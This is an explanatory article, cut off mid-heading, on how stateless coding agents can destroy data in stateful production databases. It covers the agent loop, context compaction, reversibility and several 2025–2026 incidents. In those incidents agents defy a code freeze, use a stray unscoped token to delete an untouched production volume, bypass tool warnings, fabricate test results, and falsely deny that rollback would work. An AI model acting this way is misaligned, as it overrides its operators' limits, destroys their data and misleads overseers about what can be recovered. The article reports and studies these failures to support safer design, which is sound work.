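# Stateless AI coding agents and irreversible changes to production databases

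## What does it mean for a coding agent to be stateless and a database stateful?

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes commands, and the program runs them on a real computer and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Developers use coding agents mostly to write and fix code, but an agent that can run any command in a terminal can also run commands on a database, where an organisation keeps records of its customers, orders and payments. In several public incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents deleted such data from live systems.

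A system is stateful if it retains information from one use to the next, and stateless if it does not. A language model is stateless because it keeps nothing between calls, while a database is stateful because it is meant to keep what people write to it. Both properties are deliberate and useful, but difficulty arises when a model with no record of its earlier calls sends commands to a database that keeps all their effects.

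### One turn of a coding agent

The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the model's input, runs the commands and, where its settings require, asks a person for approval. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex's harness does this.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to remove the test accounts from a customer database. Codex sends the model a list that includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without approval, any standing instructions for the project, the current directory and, at the end, the developer's request. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness. The most powerful one is usually a shell, which executes terminal commands.

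The model takes in the whole list as one text and produces either a message for the developer or a request for a tool. Here it might request a shell command that queries the database for every account with a test email address. The harness runs the query, appends the request and the output to the list, and sends the longer list back. The model might then request a command that deletes those accounts. If its settings allow, the harness runs that too and appends the database's reply. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool request. Bolin calls everything from the developer's request to that final message one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

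Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write the same loop as an algorithm. Let Iₜ be the text that the harness has gathered by step t. The model receives Iₜ and returns a response Rₜ, which may include tool requests. The harness executes them and obtains results Eₜ. The next input is then

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {Rₜ} ∪ Eₜ

Everything that accumulates in this formula is held in the harness. Apart from what the developer types and what the harness adds by itself, information about the outside world enters only through Eₜ. The agent's information about a database therefore consists of the query results in Iₜ, which show the data as it was when each query ran. If a colleague adds a thousand rows a minute later, Iₜ doesn't reflect them until the agent queries the database again. Tirmazi and colleagues based their description on the published code of Codex, and report that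 Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents have the same core design.

Iₜ can't grow indefinitely, because each model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account in one call. When the history approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary, which later calls use instead. Engineers call this context compaction.

### Where the memory is

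Training sets a model's internal numbers, and an ordinary call does not change them. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that every call starts from the same blank slate, and that the surrounding software replays the entire conversation each time to make the exchange seem continuous. Programs that use Anthropic's standard interface must by default send the full history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

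Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. In Anthropic's version, still in beta, a conversation expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and can store whole conversations without that limit. Storing the transcript does not give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input on each new call in a chain of stored responses. Codex did not chain stored responses when Bolin wrote, mainly because its developers wanted to keep every request fully stateless and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data.

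A session, or one continuous conversation with the agent, therefore has a memory only because the harness stores it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result to a file on the developer's machine, so the developer can close the program and later resume the session with its history. A new session starts without that history. If the agent found yesterday that a certain table feeds the payroll, but the finding was recorded only in that conversation, the agent will start a new session today without knowing it.

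Information reaches a new session only if a person or program has written it down where the harness or the agent will read it. Anthropic describes two ways this happens in Claude Code. People write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The model also writes its own notes about corrections, preferences and decisions, through a feature called auto memory. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, whichever comes first, and the model can open the more detailed files when it needs them. The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's session on another laptop starts without them. Codex has a comparable feature, but it was off by default in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in the project's own files.

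Anthropic states that Claude treats these notes as context and that the harness does not enforce them, so a line in CLAUDE.md forbidding changes to the live database does not by itself block a command that changes it.

An agent can also recover much of the missing context by inspecting the code, its change history, and the database itself. But a database mostly records the current data, and much less often why the data is that way. An agent in a new session can see that a table is empty, but may not be able to tell whether a colleague emptied it on purpose or an agent emptied it by mistake an hour earlier.

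The word "stateless" thus describes the model exactly and a fresh session fairly well, but it can be wrong about a product as a whole, because some products are built to supply the missing state. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced a service, built with Amazon, that carries history, the state of tools and workflows, and the limits on an agent's permissions from step to step. AWS offers a preview of a related service, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, which puts the Codex harness inside a runtime that handles memory. The model inside such a product is still stateless, but the software around it stores more and passes more back to it.

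### What a database keeps

These databases are mostly relational, which means they hold data in tables. A table of customers has one row for each customer and a column for each kind of fact, such as name, email address or joining date. The schema defines the tables, their columns, the type of value each column accepts, and rules that the rows must follow, such as "every order must belong to an existing customer".

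Programs and people work on these databases in a language called SQL. `SELECT` reads rows, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes values in them, and `DELETE` removes them. Other commands act on the database's structure. `CREATE TABLE` makes a table, `ALTER TABLE` changes its columns or rules, and `DROP TABLE` removes it along with every row in it. A small difference in a command can greatly change its effect. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7` removes one customer, if the `id` column identifies customers uniquely. Without `WHERE id = 7`, the same command tries to remove all of them.

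Most organisations run more than one copy of a database. Production is the live copy that real users depend on. Staging is a copy for testing, where a mistake does little harm. Because staging imitates production, the two usually have the same tables and accept the same commands. They differ in the address a command is sent to and the credentials sent with it, neither of which need appear in the command itself.

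Databases have a built-in way to undo changes through transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. *Transactions and multi step operations*, an Aalto University course text, describes the three commands involved: `BEGIN` opens the transaction, `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` discards them and returns the database to its state before `BEGIN`. Until the commit, other users do not see the intermediate steps, according to *Transactions*, a chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

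A client has to request this protection. By default, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, according to the manual's page *BEGIN*. If an agent sends a lone `DELETE` under that default, the deletion is already permanent when the harness appends the reply to the context, so the model's first chance to notice an error comes after the commit.

### Two kinds of state and four kinds of action

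*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formalizes this mismatch by splitting an agent's state at time t into a pair (Eₜ, Wₜ). The epistemic state Eₜ is the agent's context and accumulated information, and the world state Wₜ is the set of changes its actions have made outside. (This Eₜ is unrelated to the tool results above.) A harness can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the context off at an earlier point, but the world state can be rolled back only as far as the agent's actions permit.

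In Claude Code, the harness takes a snapshot before the model edits a file, so the developer can undo the edit by pressing a key twice. Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cannot cover actions on databases and other remote systems. A developer can also fork a session, which copies its history into a new session and leaves the original intact, but the database isn't copied, so both sessions act on the same tables. If someone rewinds a conversation to a point before a `DELETE`, the context again describes the table as full, but the deleted rows are still missing from the database.

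Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the world state. The database examples in this table are illustrations of their definitions.

| Kind of action | Condition | Database example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It does not modify the world state | A `SELECT` that lists customers |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | An `UPDATE` that switches one customer's newsletter setting from on to off; a second `UPDATE` switches it back |
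| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action leads to an acceptable state | An `UPDATE` that puts a wrong price live for an hour; the shop refunds those who paid it |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A committed `DELETE` of the only copy of some records |

In ordinary computing usage, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and Zhai and colleagues apply that definition to the "idempotent" class. But deleting customer 7 also meets this definition and is not harmless, so the condition that matters is the one in the table.

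For a reversible action a, the definition requires an inverse a⁻¹ such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec(a) is the effect of carrying out a, the circle means the right-hand action happens first, and id is the operation that changes nothing. Doing a and then its inverse must leave the world exactly as it was.

This condition is hard to meet because the information needed to reverse the action has to survive it. In the newsletter example, suppose the agent switches the setting off for every customer at once. Customers who had it on now look the same as those who had it off, and no command can tell them apart using the table alone. Switching everyone back on would not restore the original table. An exact inverse exists only if the old values survive in a copy, a log or a transaction that is still open.

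For the same reason, `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7` has no fixed place in the table. Inside an open transaction it is reversible, because `ROLLBACK` restores the row and nobody else saw it disappear. After the commit, `ROLLBACK` no longer helps, but an `INSERT` can still restore the same values if someone kept an exact copy of the row and nothing has yet reacted to its absence. If the only copy is last night's backup and the customer changed address this morning, the row comes back with the old address and somebody has to write to the customer, which is compensation. If there is no copy, the deletion is irreversible, and Zhai and colleagues give deleting unique data without a backup as one example of this class. The class can also change later without any further action by the agent. When the last backup containing the row expires, a deletion that somebody could have repaired becomes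 irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues assign each tool to a class in advance, and define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. That works for a tool that only books a venue or only sends an email. But a coding agent's shell can perform all four kinds of action, so we can learn little about it from a ratio that counts tools. For databases, we have to classify a particular command on a particular system at a particular time.

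Their main conclusion still holds. Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, even a very capable model can't fully satisfy the user, because none of the actions still available would do so. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it adds little that is new. It also covers only what happens after the action, and a better or better-informed model might not have run the command in the first place.

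The paper's experiments modestly support the idea that late corrections harm results more when actions are hard to undo. Agents built on DeepSeek-V3 carried out tasks such as planning an event, and the user changed the instructions partway through. A separate instance of DeepSeek's chat model scored the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, agents that used the paper's rollback method scored 0.19 points below agents that had the revised instructions from the start. When some tools were neither, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points. However, the gap did not widen steadily as the share of reversible tools fell, and the tools were simulated and none was a production database.

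## What happened when agents damaged production data?

In four public incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, an agent doing ordinary development work ran a command that destroyed data in a production database. Most of what we know comes from the people who owned the data. Some of them wrote within a day or two, and press reports kept repeating their early statements after later statements had corrected them.

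### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit runs a platform on which people build apps by describing them to a coding agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, tried it in July 2025. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, he spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts. Replit supplied both the agent and the database.

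Lemkin then declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent changed the live system and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). He had also given it a standing order to show all proposed changes before implementing them (SFist, 2025). A Japanese overview, @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, counts 11 instructions not to change anything and reports that the agent's reasoning described re-creating the table as the cleanest fix. Fortune does not give the exact command, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had been able to delete production data.

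When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent falsely told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback also reverts database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the Spanish blog post credits Replit with the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had produced fake data and fabricated test results. If Lemkin had given up because of the false statement about rollback, it might have done more lasting harm than the deletion. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

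The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and many reports treated this as a confession. But the model had no memory of choosing the command. A later call generated a plausible account of the mistake from the transcript, much as an outside reader could, so the account is poor evidence of why the earlier call produced the command. Such explanations are still useful when they include details that people can check, such as an empty query result or the wording of a rule.

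### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move the website of a newer project to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The fullest first-hand account is by Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and he added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

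Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages. `terraform plan` shows what it would change to match a written configuration, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform project as the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it. The rest happened within about an hour:

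1. Grigorev had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six.
2. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so it began applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. In the interview he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
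4. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder across from the old laptop as an archive, and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the whole production platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude had trouble deleting some of the resources one by one and proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner and simpler. Grigorev saw this, thought it sensible and let it run.

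Terraform then deleted everything on the list, including the database, the network and the load balancers. AWS deleted the database's automated snapshots, which are stored copies, along with it. Grigorev had expected to restore one of them but found none in his console. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff found a snapshot on Amazon's side that he couldn't see, and restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

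Fortune (2026) traced the disaster to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. But the missing state file alone could only make Terraform create duplicate resources. If Claude had run `terraform destroy` before unpacking the archive, the command would have removed the duplicates and left production alone. The command became dangerous because unpacking the archive restored the missing state during a cleanup that was safe only without it.

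### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent came upon a credential that did not match while doing a routine task in the staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

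Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was looking for an API token, a string that authorises one program's requests to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed destructive operations at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent used it to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request, which identified a volume (a unit of storage) but didn't mention staging or production. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

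The backups appeared to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Many reports mention only the loss. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that the company had permanently lost months of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" in an AI-generated summary. Abdelwahab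 explained for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting damage was therefore an outage of more than a day and a lot of manual work.

Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but this explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. The rules are better evidence because Crane checked them and found them consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. One rule was never to guess. Another prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it mentioned only commands for Git, the tool that tracks versions of code. The agent's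 request to delete a storage volume therefore violated that rule's evident purpose but not its literal terms.

### A personal website, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied a live database within ten minutes. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected the model, running in Claude Code's Ultracode mode, directly to the site's database at Supabase, a hosting service. The agent was allowed to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the schema and content, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

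The agent did the damage by running `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a tool for managing a database's schema, and this command compares two versions of a schema. To work out what a series of migrations (scripted schema changes) would produce, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it empties before replaying the migrations from the beginning. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied production and started rebuilding it from an out-of-date set of migrations.

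The reset affected all 22 tables and deleted users, reviews, likes and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, no longer existed afterward because the old migrations did not define them. A few minutes later the agent stopped work and reported that it had destroyed the database. Backups covered only part of the loss, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

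Antipov's headline describes an agent that mixed up production and test. The command fits that description, but the model may instead have had the correct information that the database was live and failed to account for what Prisma does to a shadow database. A reminder in the context that the database was live would help prevent confusion between the environments, but perhaps not a mistake about the tool.

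### Was forgetting the cause?

The table compares the cases. "Wrong belief" here means that the command made sense only if something false were true of the environment.

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Personal website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a front end, then change nothing during a freeze | Move a website, then delete duplicate resources | Routine work in staging | Rework pages, repair the schema |
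| Command | Re-creation of a table, as @IT reports | `terraform destroy` | `volumeDelete` | `prisma migrate diff`, with production as the shadow database |
| Access | A development agent could write to production | Permission checks off; one state file for everything | A token with account-wide powers in an unrelated file | Direct access that the developer granted |
| Data afterwards | Recovered | Recovered after about 24 hours | Recovered by 27 April | Mostly recovered or rebuilt |
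| Did the model forget something? | Possible, but no direct evidence | No evidence; the operator forgot the state file | No evidence | No evidence |
| Wrong belief about the environment? | Possible | Yes, about what the state file listed | Probably, about which environment the volume served | Probably, or about how Prisma works |
| Disregarded instruction? | Yes, the freeze | Partly; the operator then accepted the command | Yes, rules against guessing and destructive actions | None reported |

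A model's lack of memory is not the documented cause of any of the four incidents. It is hardest to rule out at Replit, where the conversation had run for nine days and the harness may have shortened it. Fortune doesn't reproduce the model's context before the deletion, so we can't tell whether the freeze was still in it. Forgetting is much less likely at PocketOS, because the rules were in standing instructions rather than an earlier conversation, and the agent quoted them when Crane asked for an explanation. At DataTalks.Club, the agent itself had unpacked the archive not long before it proposed `terraform destroy`.

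The agent's wrong belief is the best-supported cause of the DataTalks.Club incident, because Grigorev can explain each step without relying on the agent's own account. For PocketOS, a wrong belief is an inference. The agent had a staging task and no evident reason to delete a production volume, so it was probably mistaken about what the volume was. Crane's post contains no reasoning from before the command that would confirm this.

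An agent can also break an instruction because it is mistaken about its environment. This seems to have happened in September 2026, in a case involving files rather than a database. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One job involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to a location elsewhere on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared the test folder, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that Git would have needed to restore them. The agent broke the instruction, but apparently during a cleanup that would have been acceptable if the junctions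 had been ordinary folders, and a firmer instruction would not have shown it where they led.

### Who was to blame?

Replit had made the agent and hosted the database, so it could not blame another company. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, improvements to rollback, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. In the later cases, different companies supplied the model, the harness and the infrastructure, which left more room for dispute about who was responsible.

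Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. In his view, the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive commands did nothing. He faulted Railway for letting a single request erase production data without confirmation, storing backups beside the data they were supposed to protect, and issuing a token without warning him what it could do. He left Anthropic's responsibility for another post.

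Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, partly defended the company. He said the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like one from any other program, and that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project. But he conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the system carried out such requests at once, while the company's own dashboard allowed 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Railway has since removed that difference. On Abdelwahab's account, Crane was wrong to write that nobody could restrict a token to one environment. Crane also complained that tokens could not be restricted to particular operations. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes don't solve that problem, because they limit only where a token works, and one that covered production might still have been able to delete the volume.

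Others blamed the operators. The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming disasters, found Railway's all-powerful tokens a terrible idea but also criticised PocketOS for storing one in its code. In the DataTalks.Club case, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributed the loss to improper supervision. Financial Express' *‘Prompt like a 6-year-old’* quotes a startup founder, Varunram Ganesh, who said Grigorev told Claude to destroy things and was then surprised when it did. Ganesh's account leaves out the order to spare production and the switched state file. But Grigorev did see the command and let it run, and he blames himself rather than Claude. He says the real fault lay in a process that let Claude reach production at all.

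The makers of the agents have said less. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the PocketOS recovery. OpenAI did comment on a similar problem in July 2026, after reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. The model tried to create a temporary home folder by changing the setting that holds the home folder's location, and deleted the user's actual home folder by mistake. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" by the model, admitting an error while drawing attention to the settings that users had chosen.

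Prisma, which makes database tools, describes another case. An agent given a request about one schema field dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to production and the tool did not check for this. Prisma argues that agents often bypass warnings that keep them from finishing a task. Error messages in such tools make this easy because they name the option that turns the warning off. Prisma has a product to defend, but the point also counts against tool makers, who wrote those messages for people.

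Each party can blame another because several failures had to coincide. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue that the danger often lies in a combination of settings, credentials and tools, even when each part works as documented. (A CVE is a public identifier for a flaw in a particular product.) The three work for a company that sells security technology for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but the PocketOS incident fits it well. The request would have failed if the token had been limited to domain operations. A delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion, and he would presumably have refused if the agent had asked first.

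I think Railway was more responsible for that loss than Crane was. Railway was able to change how deletion worked for all its customers within days. Crane could have kept the token out of his files, but he had no clear warning of what it could do. Neither party's responsibility excuses the agent, which deleted a volume nobody had asked it to touch.

### Why incidents give no rate

These incidents prove that agents can destroy production data, and they show how it happens. They can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because a rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions when one could have occurred, and public incidents supply neither.

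Counts of harmful events can be too low, because a company that quietly restores its data may never tell anyone, or too high, because a founder's angry post can lead to dozens of articles. Lists of incidents also repeat the errors in those articles. One report in the AI Incident Database's entry on the July case dates it to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July. Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was responsible. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television programme. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

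The number of occasions is harder still to find, because news reports don't include how many sessions had write access to a production database. A handful of disasters could come from a few thousand such sessions or from many millions. For the same reason, we can't tell from the incidents whether agents delete databases more often than human engineers do. Logs of ordinary use can supply a denominator, as in the Anthropic usage data that @IT summarises.

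In ordinary use, agents also run destructive commands that do no harm, and these rarely become news. Salomon and colleagues give an anonymised example from a review of one organisation. Three developers on a team had turned off approval for individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. Their development environments also contained credentials for production databases. During legitimate debugging, two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE` in production. Each dropped a temporary table that the developer had created shortly before and planned to rebuild. The reviewers compared the agents' settings and session records with the database's query logs, and concluded that the developers had authorised the work and that no production data was lost. The organisation did not class either event as an incident.

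Salomon and colleagues can't release the underlying records, and they say the example doesn't estimate how common such events are. It does show why counting destructive commands would overstate the harm and counting disasters would understate the exposure. These agents had the same access and lack of approvals as those in the public losses, and no control distinguished a scratch table from one the business needed.

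## How does forgetting lead to a damaging command, and would lasting memory prevent it?

It is unclear whether forgetting caused any of the public incidents, because outsiders rarely see what was in a model's context before it acted. Researchers can answer part of the question by giving a model a rule, removing it from the context, and counting how often the model then breaks it.

An agent can lack the information it needs for three reasons:

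- Nobody wrote a fact down, so a new session starts without it. The fact might be which database is live, why an odd table exists, or that a freeze is on.
- The developer stated a rule earlier in the session, but compaction removed it.
- A stored note or state file supplies an old fact, and the system has changed since.

None of these does damage unless the model also fills the gap with a wrong assumption and proposes a command that relies on it, and the harness and the database let the command through. Suppose a developer tells an agent to leave the table `orders_old` alone because the company's auditors still need it. Fifty tool calls later, compaction shortens the history, and the summary omits that instruction. The developer then asks for a clean-up of unused tables. No program reads from `orders_old`, so the model assumes nobody needs it and proposes `DROP TABLE orders_old`. The agent's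 credentials allow the command, and the database deletes the table.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Sundarani (2026), writing for Prisma in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, says that an agent with no instructions about databases will run its experiments on whatever database address it finds in the project's settings. That address often belongs to the development database that the whole team shares. When migrations conflict, some agents have concluded that the cleanest fix is to reset the database. Sundarani describes this as the agent filling a gap that the team left, rather than as misbehaviour. The address in a settings file doesn't show who else depends on the database, so the model falls back on patterns from its training data.

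The closest thing to a measurement is a control condition in an experiment on compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models requests that a policy would forbid, but left the policy out. The models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. That figure depends heavily on the choice of requests. For example, emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is normal at most companies, so a model has no reason to refuse unless it has been told about a ban. But many database rules also make sense only to people who know the organisation, so a model has no reason to follow them unless it has been told about them.

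### What compaction removes

Chen's main experiment tested what happens when a model receives a rule and the harness then compacts the history. Each scenario was a single session that began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and then ended with a request whose natural completion would break the rule. The model answered the request with one tool call. A program checked the call for the forbidden effect but never executed it.

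To separate the effect of compaction from everything else, Chen compared the same request with and without it:

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

Here H is the history, including the rule, C(H) is its compacted version, and r is the request. The value v is the probability that model M breaks the rule given the inputs in brackets. If Δ is above zero, compaction alone has made violations more likely.

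The main run had 1,323 episodes: nine tasks, seven models and seven conditions, with three repetitions of each. With the full history in view, no model ever broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. It also depended greatly on the rule:

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
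|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Organisation's own policy | 67 |
| Email nobody outside the company | Organisation's own policy | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | Organisation's own policy | 43 |
| Buy nothing above $100 | Organisation's own policy | 43 |
| Run database commands only in the approved region | Organisation's own policy | 33 |
| Do not drop production tables | General safety norm | 14 |
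| Do not read a private SSH key | General safety norm | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's Social Security number | General safety norm | 0 |
| Do not turn off audit logging | General safety norm | 0 |

On average, violations rose by 50 points for the organisation's own policies and by 6 for the general norms. Models learn in training to be careful with production data, so they often refuse to drop a production table even after the explicit ban has disappeared. The 14-point rise for that rule represents three of 21 episodes, too few for a precise estimate. A rule such as "leave `orders_old` alone" is more like the policies in the upper half of the table, because a model could not have learned in training that `orders_old` matters.

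Further tests support the explanation that the models broke rules because the summaries had omitted them. For five of the models, a separate judge model checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents never violated the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary included it, but did so in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. When Chen edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand, violations reached 60% without the rule and returned to zero when it was put back. The same model also followed the rule when given a long, uncompacted history, so length alone was not the cause.

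The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 kept every rule in the main run, but broke 53% of the rules in a smaller set when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model. A team that picks a careful agent can therefore still lose rules if its harness uses another model to write the summaries.

Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, so the 30% is not a general rate for coding agents. As the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Chen also found no loss when the rule was in the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context that many harnesses do not compact. The rules at risk were those that arrived in the conversation, in stored notes or in tool output. Someone who can plant text in the material an agent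 reads can also make compaction more likely to drop a rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used much longer histories and let the agent carry out its actions in a simulated mailbox. They modelled the test on an incident in February 2026, when a director of alignment at Meta reported that an agent called OpenClaw was rapidly deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, but was instructed not to act until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion.

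In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). The first rate is close to Chen's 38%, although the task was different. In both experiments, most agents that had lost the rule still did no harm on that occasion.

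### What real coding sessions lose

Both of those experiments used artificial sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also examined 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code, each with at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 instructions that the developers had given before a compaction, and another model call judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

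The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall. They lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The last two groups include the instructions that protect a database, such as asking before each migration, using only the staging copy, and not touching the billing tables.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that a prohibition is needed only to continue it correctly. The agent can also recover much of the other information that the summary omits. A function it has written is still in a file, and it can query the schema again for a table's columns. But it can't recover a developer's instruction by querying the database, and the instruction may exist only in the conversation.

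The losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that is dropped once rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries.

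Estimates of how many instructions survive summarisation vary widely. The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of the instructions the experimenters inserted, and at most 29% of those that occurred naturally in programming tasks. These tests mostly used small open models and usually placed the instruction at the very beginning of a history of about 100,000 tokens. The Claude Code sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary commercial use, but there are only 44 of them, and Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the lost instructions led to any harmful action.

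### Putting the rule back

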